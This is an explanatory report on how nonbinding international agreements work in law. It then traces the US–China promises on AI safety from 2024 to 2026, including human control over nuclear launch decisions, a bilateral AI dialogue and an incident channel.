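# Nonbinding international agreements on AI safety: how they are negotiated and whether they constrain states and developers

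## What makes an international agreement nonbinding

A nonbinding international agreement is a text that governments agree on without taking on any obligation under international law. Governments write many of them, on subjects as varied as forests, piracy and the return of stolen assets. The promises that the United States and China have made to each other about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) are also nonbinding. If one country breaks such a promise, the other can protest or refuse to cooperate on something else, but it cannot accuse that country of breaking international law.

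Binding agreements are usually treaties. Treaties rest on the old rule *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), and a state that breaks one owes the other side reparation, though there may be no way to enforce this. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, so a dispute over an AI treaty between them might never reach a judge. "Soft law" is a looser term for norms without legal force, including nonbinding agreements, codes and guidelines, some of them for companies.

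### Intention decides, not the title

An international agreement is nonbinding if the states that made it did not mean to bind themselves in law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main treaty on how treaties work, applies whatever a text is called. A "memorandum of understanding" can therefore be a treaty, and so can a "declaration", though it usually isn't.

*Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025), written for the UN's International Law Commission, is the fullest recent survey of the case law. Forteau divides the International Court of Justice's approach into three periods. The Court first looked above all at a text's actual terms and the circumstances of its drafting. In the second period, it named no general method. Since a 2018 judgment between Bolivia and Chile, it has asked what the parties intended, and it considers all the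 evidence when the text does not settle that question.

"Intention" here is judged by what the governments accepted in the text, not by what a minister privately meant. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting about their territorial dispute, and Bahrain's minister later said he had never meant to conclude a treaty. The Court saw no need to consider what he had meant. It held that the minutes bound Bahrain because they listed commitments the two governments had accepted and did not merely record who had said what.

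Drafters who want to avoid this outcome choose their verbs carefully, because "shall", "agree" and "undertake" suggest a legal obligation, while "should" and "intend" suggest there is none. Forteau collects several governments' descriptions of their own practice, which they submitted to the UN. In nonbinding texts, Portugal writes "will" and "decide" where a treaty would have "shall" and "agree". Malaysia does much the same, though its officials warned that other countries may read the same words differently. "Will" is especially awkward because most readers take it as a firm promise. Portuguese drafters also prefer "signatories" to "parties" and "section" to "article", and Iran generally avoids even the word "agreement".

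Plainly stating that a text is not binding is a safer way to keep it nonbinding than any choice of verb. When France challenged a set of guidelines that the European Commission had concluded with the United States, the European Court of Justice found them nonbinding because they included a statement that regulators "intend to apply" them "on a voluntary basis". The court reached that conclusion without weighing each "should" and "will".

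Without such a line, the test can be hard to apply. In 2002 China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations signed a declaration on conduct in the South China Sea. It looks much like a treaty, with a preamble, signatures and states that call themselves "Parties" and "undertake" to settle disputes peacefully. China later argued before an arbitral tribunal that it was binding. The arbitrators disagreed, because much of the text restated duties the parties already had or listed things they "may explore", and because both the negotiating record and the parties' later conduct suggested a political document. The arbitrators also rejected China's argument that several political statements can reinforce one another until they become law. By that reasoning, an AI pledge does not become binding because two governments restate it at every summit.

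By contrast, the Court held that a memorandum between Somalia and Kenya about their maritime boundary was a treaty. The memorandum had a clause on entry into force, and the ministers who signed it had declared that their governments had authorized them to sign. Kenya registered it with the UN as a treaty, and Somalia took almost five years to object.

The method fails in some cases. Switzerland told the Commission that some texts use full legal language but include a "not binding" clause, and that others are too ambiguous for anyone to establish a shared intention. For the ambiguous texts, it suggested falling back on the least common denominator, under which there may be no treaty if at least one side did not want one.

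### The International Law Commission's draft conclusions

The International Law Commission is a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 1947 to develop and codify international law. It took up nonbinding agreements in 2023, with Forteau as special rapporteur, the member who prepares the drafts. A UN funding crisis shortened the 2025 session and pushed the debate on his second report into 2026, according to Santalova, an assistant to the Russian member, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*. The Commission's Drafting Committee adopted five draft conclusions between 19 and 28 May 2026, and the full Commission provisionally adopted them on 5 June, according to the Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026). The conclusions create no rules for states, and members stressed throughout that they were clarifying existing practice.

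The first two conclusions set out the purpose of the exercise and leave governments' own drafting procedures unchanged. The third defines a non-legally binding international agreement as a written agreement between states, between international organizations, or between a state and an international organization, that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. The definition also covers agreements by ministries, cities and government agencies, so a memorandum between two countries' AI safety institutes would presumably count. Under the fourth, whether an agreement is binding depends on the participants' intention. If they don't state it expressly, the reader has to infer it case by case from a set of elements taken together. The Commission has yet to agree on a list of those elements, and Forteau is due to propose one in 2027.

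The fifth conclusion caused the sharpest disagreement about the test. Forteau had first proposed that an express statement by all the parties "is sufficient" to identify their intention. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the Second and Third Reports on Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, supported this and opposed any softening adverb, because there is no reason to doubt parties who have stated what they intend. Others feared that governments could write a text full of obligations and escape them all by adding one sentence. Fife (2026), the committee's chair, describes the disagreement in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. One view was that a "not binding" clause should create a presumption. Some members wanted no presumptions at all, and added that the absence of such a clause should not be enough to make a text binding. The committee settled on "normally sufficient",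 which gives the clause great weight but allows a reader to look further if, for example, the same text also provides for the settlement of disputes.

This has little practical importance for a two-sentence summit statement. It would matter more for a long nonbinding text with detailed duties to test AI systems and a complaints procedure, because those provisions could suggest that the text is binding despite its disclaimer.

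Members also argued over the word "agreement". Colombia prefers "instrument" because "agreement" suggests a legal commitment to its officials, and Russian practice uses the term "international intergovernmental acts that are not treaties". Oyarzábal defended "agreement" because it implies some mutual commitment. "Instrument" would also cover a joint communiqué of purely political declarations, which in Oyarzábal's view is not a nonbinding agreement. That position is narrower than the case law supports. When Greece relied on a joint communiqué with Turkey in the 1970s, the International Court of Justice found no binding commitment in it, but only after examining its terms and context, because its form alone did not settle the question. The committee kept "agreement" and added a paragraph to reassure states that use the word differently.

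The words "as such" in the definition allow for a nonbinding agreement to have legal consequences. It may, for instance, serve as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have already signed, and it may have effects under a country's domestic law. Santalova reports that some members found it almost paradoxical that a text without legal force could have legal implications. Others replied that such agreements do not exist in a legal vacuum. The Commission has postponed most of that debate until 2027.

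### How US law treats nonbinding agreements

Under the US Constitution, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to make a treaty. Presidents also make "executive agreements", which bind the country internationally without that vote. A nonbinding agreement needs no vote either, and for a long time the executive branch had no general duty to tell Congress about one.

Negotiators choose nonbinding texts partly to avoid the domestic hurdles to binding agreements, according to *Nonbinding International Agreements*, a presentation by Hathaway, a Yale law professor. Their other reasons include speed, flexibility and sometimes secrecy. The harder a country makes it to conclude a binding agreement, the stronger the incentive to do without one. Hathaway does not consider this improper in itself, but sees a problem when officials keep the text from colleagues in their own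 government, leave the foreign partner unsure whether the deal is binding, or use the nonbinding form to escape democratic scrutiny.

In December 2022 Congress used the annual defence authorization act to extend the reporting rules for executive agreements to "qualifying" nonbinding instruments. A text qualifies if there is good reason to expect that it will significantly affect American foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member (the senior member from the other party) of a congressional foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. The agency that made the agreement has 15 days to report it to the State Department, and Congress must receive it within the month after its conclusion. The department must also publish it online within 120 days after it takes effect, unless it is classified or another exception applies.

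These rules don't give Congress a veto. They also leave a large gap by exempting nonbinding agreements made by the Department of Defense, the armed services and the intelligence agencies. A White House or State Department agreement with China on AI safety would very likely fall under the rules, but an agreement between the two defence ministries on military AI might not be reported to Congress under them. It is unclear how well the rules fit an understanding that two leaders reach in conversation without writing a joint text.

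### A binding AI treaty, and four weaker kinds of promise

Some states have written a treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention uses "shall" throughout to state obligations. For example, each party "shall adopt or maintain" the measures needed to carry it out. A state that signs the convention becomes a party only when it ratifies it. The United States signed in 2024. China took no part in the negotiations.

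The convention shows that an agreement can be legally binding without being especially strict on the issues that most worry rival powers. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and they have wide discretion over how to deal with private companies.

Most international promises about AI safety are weaker in form than binding agreements. The firmest nonbinding form is a joint statement, a single text that two governments have agreed word for word, so in any later dispute about it they would both be working from the same wording.

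Parallel readouts are weaker evidence of an agreement. A readout is a government's published account of a meeting, and each side usually issues one after a summit. The two may match closely, as they did in 2024 when the American and Chinese presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But when a promise appears in only one account, an outsider cannot tell whether both sides agreed to it or only one side described the conversation that way. Parallel readouts also fit poorly with the Commission's definition, which requires an agreement "made in writing". Fife mentions that the commentary might deal with oral agreements by analogy.

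A declaration by many states, such as the one that 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at Bletchley Park in 2023, has a single text. Its weakness is that the wording has to suit every government that endorses it.

A company's voluntary commitment is not an international agreement, even when a government requested and announced it. The Drafting Committee omitted "other entities" from its definition to exclude private bodies. Breaking such a commitment carries no legal penalty in itself, although a consumer protection agency might treat a false public claim about safety as deception.

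### Compliance, effect and depth

Whether a promise is binding is a separate question from whether it changes what a party does. A party complies if its conduct matches what it promised, whatever the reason. The effect of a promise is the difference between what the party did and what it would have done without the promise.

Compliance with an agreement can differ widely from its effect, as two invented cases show. In the first, ten governments promise to appoint an official responsible for AI safety, but all ten already have one, so compliance is 100% and the effect is zero. In the second, ten governments promise that independent experts will test every powerful AI system in their country before its release. Two already require this, and a few years later five do. Compliance is only 50%, but up to three governments have changed their conduct because of the promise, assuming the first two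 would have continued without it. The number may be lower because some of the three may have acted for other reasons, such as an accident at home or demands from voters.

The two promises differ in depth, meaning how far a promise requires a party to depart from what it would do anyway. The first required no departure, while the second required a large one from eight of the ten governments. A high compliance rate may therefore mean only that nobody promised much. A low rate can also mislead, because a government that goes from testing nothing to testing most of its systems has still broken the second promise, though it may have changed more than any other.

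Behaviour consistent with a document is weak evidence that the document is binding. Forteau quotes an arbitration between two Canadian provinces over their offshore boundary, in which the arbitrators had to apply international law as if the provinces were states. Nova Scotia argued that the provinces' later behaviour proved a 1964 statement had bound them. The arbitrators gave this little weight because the behaviour "may be explicable on other grounds". Nova Scotia would have had to show that the provinces behaved as they did because of the obligations in the statement. Similarly, anyone who credits an AI pledge with the restraint that followed it has to show that the pledge caused that restraint.

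It can be hard even to tell whether a party is keeping its promise. Checking this is called verification, and it is easy for some promises. For example, satellites can count missile silos. But outsiders can observe almost nothing about what an AI system does inside a military command post, so a promise to limit its use there is hard to verify.

Rivals that cannot verify much about each other sometimes settle for confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps, such as setting up a hotline or giving advance notice of a test, that help each side understand what the other is doing without limiting what either can build. Such measures are usually shallow, because a government can install a hotline and continue all its existing weapons programmes. They can still have an effect if a call during an incident keeps one side from mistaking it for an attack.

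## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

Four meetings between the American and Chinese presidents, from November 2024 to November 2026, led to some kind of promise about AI, but none led to a joint statement on it. The record consists of readouts, two parallel lists of summit outcomes, an answer at a press briefing in Beijing and a few American television interviews. These sources differ a lot in authority, so it matters who published which words.

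The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, each side published its own readout, and the talks produced no joint statement, project or set of rules. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and complained about restrictions on their AI industry, such as export controls on chips. Both sides wanted to keep talking, but they did not jointly say anything about how either should behave for another six months.

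### Lima, November 2024: the decision to use nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. According to the White House readout, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's own readout included the same affirmation. The international security scholar Erica Lonergan quotes the American wording in a later article on AI and confidence-building, Lonergan (2026), *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

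The sentence came in a passage about AI but doesn't mention the technology itself. Most readers, including Geopolitechs, have taken it as the two presidents' first confirmation that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

The promise requires very little, because "maintain" implies that people already control this decision in both countries. It could still have an effect later if one side came under pressure to automate the decision and held back because of the promise.

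The promise also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before a president decides, officers have to work out whether a radar track is a missile, what the enemy will probably do next and which responses are available. If AI systems did all of this and the president then had four minutes to approve the only option on the screen, a human would still have made the decision, and both governments could say they had kept their word. The readouts leave unclear whether "human control" means only that a person must approve a launch, or also that the person must understand the advice and have time to question it.

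Lonergan sees new risks in two nuclear powers using AI in military decision-making, even if neither lets it make the launch decision. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic. It wants both countries to consider the possible benefits of AI there and to identify red lines they can both accept. The Lima sentence sets one such line at the launch decision but does not cover the steps before it.

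### Beijing, May 2026: an agreement to talk

Donald Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. On 17 May the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which contains nothing about AI.

Two days later, in answer to a reporter's question at the Chinese foreign ministry's daily briefing, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had had constructive exchanges on AI and "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue". His reply, which the state news agency Xinhua reported in English in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), is the only official written account of the agreement. Washington issued no parallel statement. Guo gave no date, agenda or list of participants for the talks.

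The White House list shows that the two governments can make specific commitments without a treaty when they want to. It includes an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, and renewed listings for more than 400 American beef facilities, and it names four rare earths and other minerals. AI may have been missing because it belonged to a different kind of discussion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes the new Board of Trade as a body for "non-sensitive goods" that excludes AI, advanced chips and military technology.

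Trump made no clear commitment when Fox News asked him whether there was any agreement on AI guardrails. He answered that the two leaders had discussed it. Asked again, he said "That could be", added that guardrails are hard to agree on while the two countries are competing, and then said "we want to have some guardrails".

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for AI, "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Geopolitechs reproduces both interviews. "Protocol" is sometimes the title of a treaty, but Bessent seems to have meant a procedure, which nobody had yet written.

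His aim could have been the most demanding commitment in the record. "Non-state actors" presumably meant criminals and terrorists, although the term literally includes every private AI developer. "These models" could mean only the few most powerful systems, or many more. A serious promise to keep capable models away from criminals would affect how companies release them. Several Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and once a model is on the internet, neither government can choose who gets a copy.

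Bessent expected meetings to begin within four to eight weeks. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the governments had still not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. By then, the talks were expected in September. They would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump's administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

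Some outside experts wanted the talks to stay small. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical best practices, with no negotiation and no discussion of export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. These limits might have made the talks easier to hold, but they would also have removed the hardest part of Bessent's aim, because a protocol on who can obtain a model has to deal with models that anyone can download.

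### Washington, September 2026: a dialogue and an incident channel

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. A few days earlier, officials had discussed AI alongside trade talks in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. According to Lonergan, the Americans proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency".

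The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday night, after the visit had ended. Its AI passage appears word for word in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), a report by the South Korean news agency Yonhap in The Korea Times. China released its own list on Saturday, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with AI as the seventh item.

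| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
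| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

The two sides' wording is so similar that they almost certainly negotiated a common text and then each edited it. This is the best-documented promise about AI that they have made to each other, and it is close to a joint statement.

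The obvious difference is the name of the technology. Trump had decided that American documents would use "super intelligence", or SI, because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The White House reported that Xi's side had agreed to the term. China's list uses "AI" throughout, as does the headline of a report on the dialogue that Beijing Review (2026) published a few days later. Either China did not agree to the new term, or it agreed and then ignored it within a day.

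The difference is probably harmless for now, because the US government uses "SI" simply as a new name for AI. But most people who work on the technology use "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than any human. A future American official who didn't want to discuss an accident with a fairly simple military drone could point out that the channel is for SI incidents. A Chinese official could reply that China never agreed to that limit, and each could cite a published text.

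The lack of a clear definition of "incident" is a more serious gap. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what notice each side would give the other. An incident could be a cyberattack by AI agents on a foreign bank, the theft of a model from a developer, a drone that fires on the wrong ship, or a system that its own developer has lost control of. The two countries would have very different reasons to report each one. For example, a government might readily warn a rival about criminals using AI but not about an accident in its own military laboratory.

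The American proposal in New York was about notification of national security incidents, but neither published version includes the word "notification". Both sides have therefore promised to set up a channel, but not to use it to report incidents. They also haven't published a date for opening it, named an office to run it or committed to answering.

The dialogue has a deadline, but the American and Chinese versions word it slightly differently, as "by November" and "in November". The Korea Times took the American phrase as an apparent reference to the presidents' next meeting in Shenzhen. The Chinese phrase is a little clearer, and under either one the two sides should have held another exchange by the end of November.

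In a paragraph after the eight items on China's list, the two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments announced this work. The paragraph doesn't mention AI, but if two automated weapons met at sea, officers might find a military line more useful than the AI channel.

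"Human control" also came up in Washington. According to China's readout of the meeting, which Lonergan quotes, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse, and "AI must be kept under human control". None of this is in the list of eight outcomes. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi was urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, so the phrase is better read as Xi's position than as something the two men agreed.

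Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, with no enforcement or verification. That seems right, and the lack of both may also explain how the two governments agreed on almost identical wording.

### Shenzhen, November 2026: guardrails and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. This time the two governments produced no matching texts on AI. Their accounts of the meeting overlap only loosely.

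According to the English readout on the Chinese government's website, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's "safety risks" and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The only agreement the readout records between the two sides is on an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and it doesn't mention AI as part of that plan.

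Xinhua published another English version on its own website the same day, with "security risks" in place of "safety risks". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, but in English "safety" is mostly about accidents and systems that misbehave, while "security" is about attacks, theft and threats to the state. Lonergan adds that China thinks about AI's security risks partly in terms of the security of the regime and the Communist Party. Americans could use the first translation to support talks about runaway AI systems, or the second to support talks about Chinese hackers, and in either case they might not expect China to discuss protecting the Party.

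Xinhua, China's state news agency, published its fuller readout in Chinese, as *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; Yang and Wang, 2026). In it, Xi uses the normal Chinese term for AI, *rengong zhineng*. Xinhua uses Trump's term, *chaoji zhineng* ("super intelligence"), only when reporting his remarks, in which he lists it with farm products and energy as an area for more cooperation. The version on the Chinese government's English website omits this remark.

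Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but he gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses the phrase "minimum guardrails", which could be a translation or a separate remark. Without an official text, neither wording can be confirmed. The difference could matter, because only "minimum" limits how much the guardrails would cover. The same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the guardrails apply only to the United States and China.

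The most specific claim about Shenzhen came from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC on 20 November, after returning home. Reuters printed his words in a report that appeared as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted the agreement among the main achievements of the trip, and he described it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
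- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are quite different promises. Taken literally, "any military decisions" would cover warship guns that fire at incoming missiles on their own, which navies have used for decades, if the guns' software counts as AI. The version about "major military actions" would allow those guns but might still rule out a large drone attack in which software picks the targets. The version about launching an operation would allow even that attack, as long as a person gave the order to start. No government seems likely to launch a major operation without a human being involved, so on that reading the promise would require almost no change in behavior.

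Bessent didn't define "major", which might depend on the number of people killed, the kind of target or the risk of a wider war. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid could be major by one of these measures and minor by another. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because a person who watches a screen and never intervenes is arguably involved. A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

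Whether China agreed to it is also in some doubt. The point is missing from all three Chinese accounts and, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), from every written statement released after the talks. Governments often leave things out of readouts, and Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately. But China published the promise about nuclear weapons in 2024, so it has no general objection to putting such commitments in writing. Outsiders can say only that an American minister, whose department does not run the armed forces, reported an agreement that China has not published.

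### How the promises compare

"Human control" has meant something different almost every time. In Lima, it applied only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. In China's accounts of the two later summits, it applied to AI in general, which could include anything from a chatbot to a system that its developers can no longer shut down. Bessent's version applied to military decisions and required only that humans be involved. These four statements therefore do not show repeated agreement on one principle.

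The table lists the most precise promises first, though the order is a matter of judgement and some adjacent entries could reasonably be swapped. Outsiders could most easily catch a government breaking a promise to hold a meeting. The promises that might change how either country builds or uses AI are hard for anyone to check, or are ones the two governments never put in a joint document.

| Promise | How precise is it? | Did both sides publish it? | Could anyone see a breach? |
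|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI dialogue (September 2026) | Names a forum, a subject and a month | Yes, in nearly the same words | Yes, if November passed without an exchange, unless they met in secret |
| 2. Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Names one decision, but doesn't define "human control" | Yes, in separate readouts | Probably not before a nuclear crisis, and perhaps not then |
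| 3. Incident channel (September 2026) | Names a tool, but gives no date and no definition of "incident" | Yes, in nearly the same words | Partly: each government would know if the other didn't answer, but outsiders might not |
| 4. AI dialogue (May 2026) | Names a subject, with no date or agenda | No, only China did; Bessent spoke of talks on television | Only after a long delay |
| 5. Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Three versions, with "major" and "involved" undefined | No, neither did; Bessent described it on television | Hardly, because it concerns what happens inside military systems |
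| 6. "Protocol" on non-state actors (May 2026) | States an aim, but no measures | No, neither did; Bessent described it on television | No, because there are no terms to break |
| 7. AI under human control (September and November 2026) | Covers all AI and defines nothing | No, only China did, in its own readouts | No |
| 8. "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | No content | No, neither did; Trump mentioned them | No |

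## How governments negotiate these texts

The American and Chinese promises on AI came out of two rounds of diplomacy. The first began in November 2023, when Biden and Xi agreed at a summit near San Francisco that their experts should discuss the risks of AI. The second began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Both followed much the same order. The presidents agreed to hold talks, each government chose a lead agency and a delegation, and officials settled what they would refuse to discuss. Then the delegations met, and a later summit gave the presidents a chance to announce something. Each side published its own account.

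### Who went to Geneva

In Beijing in April 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi arranged the first talks. Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that American officials stressed their policies would not be up for negotiation. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reported that nobody expected "deliverables", meaning results that a government can announce.

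About nine officials each from the United States and China met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). Two technology officials led the American side: Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

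American commentators often blame this mismatch for the meager result. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States brought technical experts to talk about the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted the Americans to lift export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander give much the same account.

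The official lists of participants only partly support Singer's account. According to the White House (2024) readout, China also sent officials from its science ministry, industry ministry, economic planning commission and internet regulator. Chhabra and Center made technology policy rather than testing AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the Geneva talks sorely lacked technical expertise because diplomats and security generalists ran them. The two accounts may differ only in how they use the word "technical". Singer seems to include officials who work on technology, while the Asia Society means people who can evaluate an advanced model.

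The heads of delegation had different jobs, though, and probably different aims. In Geopolitechs's view, China saw the dialogue as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, as climate talks once had, while the Americans wanted a specialized channel on safety, misuse and security. A commentary in Project Syndicate links the American choice of technology officials to Washington's focus on concrete risks that it can manage directly.

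A better-matched Chinese team probably would not have changed much. China wanted relief from the chip controls, and the Americans had ruled out bargaining over policy before they travelled. Two teams of engineers might have had a more useful conversation about testing, but they could not have settled the dispute over chip controls.

### The Treasury's lead in 2026

In 2026 the White House gave the talks to the Treasury because, according to the Asia Society, the AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations, which Bessent already led. The Treasury has little history in AI policy, and Bessent's small staff would have to coordinate many other agencies that wanted to take part. But *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the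 government's cybersecurity agency the lead in a voluntary scheme for seeing new models before release.

Choosing a trade negotiator also made it likely that China would send one. Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart in the trade talks, was the probable leader of the Chinese side, according to Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. Beijing also considered Ding Xuexiang, a more senior official who coordinates its technology and AI policies, but chose He Lifeng.

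The United States proposed most of the agenda. The Americans wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks by AI systems, and suggested asking AI developers in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about threats. They also wanted to raise their accusation that Chinese companies were distilling American models, which means training a cheaper model on the output of a more expensive one. Chen quotes a specialist who said Chinese officials worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

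Beijing had still not published its own agenda by early September. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, regretted this because it let the United States shape most of the proposals.

Some of the preparation went through private citizens. Chen reported that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, sounded out Chinese counterparts on the American ideas. Mundie co-chairs a "Track II" dialogue on AI, a regular meeting of people from both countries who hold no government post. Such a go-between lets a government find out whether a proposal would fail before formally making it, and deny the conversation if necessary.

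The delegations met on 20 September 2026 at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York, four days before Xi went to the White House. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, met He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang, and working-level teams continued the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Greer said the discussion excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. This kept the subject that had divided the Geneva meeting out of at least the AI part of the talks.

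The Chinese account of the day, printed in China Daily, includes only one sentence on AI: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." It doesn't mention the American proposal that the two countries notify each other of incidents. Four days later, China's commerce ministry publicized the meeting more openly, calling it the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

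Beijing's silence in between was useful because publishing the American proposal on the first day would have forced it to accept or reject the proposal in public before the presidents met. By the end of the week, the proposal had become an incident channel with no explicit duty to notify anyone.

The summit probably helped produce that result by setting a deadline. Chen found that Chinese officials had repeatedly told the Americans they saw the AI talks as a major deliverable for the leaders' meeting. At the time, a Treasury spokesperson said only that the two sides "may meet in October". A deadline gives both governments a reason to finish, but it also favours terms they can accept in a few days, which seldom require a new policy.

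Governments sometimes hold the same policy before they negotiate. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that at Lima each side already wanted, for its own reasons, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, so the governments negotiated only when and where to announce that position.

The September dialogue did not settle what the next one would cover. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That agenda is closer to what the Americans had wanted at Geneva than to a trade negotiation, although a trade negotiator was now in charge of the talks.

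### Expertise without authority

The Asia Society analysis, which predates the September summit, attributes the difficulty of choosing a delegation to an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. The officials who know how to test an advanced model are usually not the ones with the authority to make decisions.

On the American side, most of the expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let it evaluate their models, but it can't block a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days because of his earlier work at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations temporarily. The NSA has AI expertise and far more influence, but a spy agency is an awkward choice for a first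 conversation with China. The Energy Department has tested models for nuclear risks in classified settings since 2024, but its remit is narrow.

China has no equivalent of CAISI. Its internet regulator controls what AI services may publish, the industry ministry sets technical standards, the planning commission steers investment, and the security ministries and the armed forces have their own interests. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which foreigners sometimes mistake for CAISI's counterpart, is a network of institutes. It does no testing itself, but some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The foreign and commerce ministries, which conduct talks abroad, can't give orders to any of the others.

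Suppose the United States proposed that each country warn the other when a new model passes some threshold of hacking ability. Bessent could promise the warning with Trump's approval, but he would need someone else to measure the ability, such as CAISI, which couldn't make the promise itself. He Lifeng would also need someone else to do the measuring, and he would have to persuade China's security ministries to let a trade official tell Washington about a Chinese model. This division of authority would make the agreement hard to carry out even if the two governments trusted each other completely.

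The argument is a persuasive explanation of why detailed agreements are difficult, but it is less convincing about the Geneva channel. The Asia Society holds that the channel did not survive the 2025 change of president primarily because generalists staffed it. Geopolitechs notes that the new administration was lukewarm about AI safety talks with China and concentrated on chips, and it's hard to see how sending model testers would have changed that. The Asia Society itself accepts that mistrust and competition remain fundamental.

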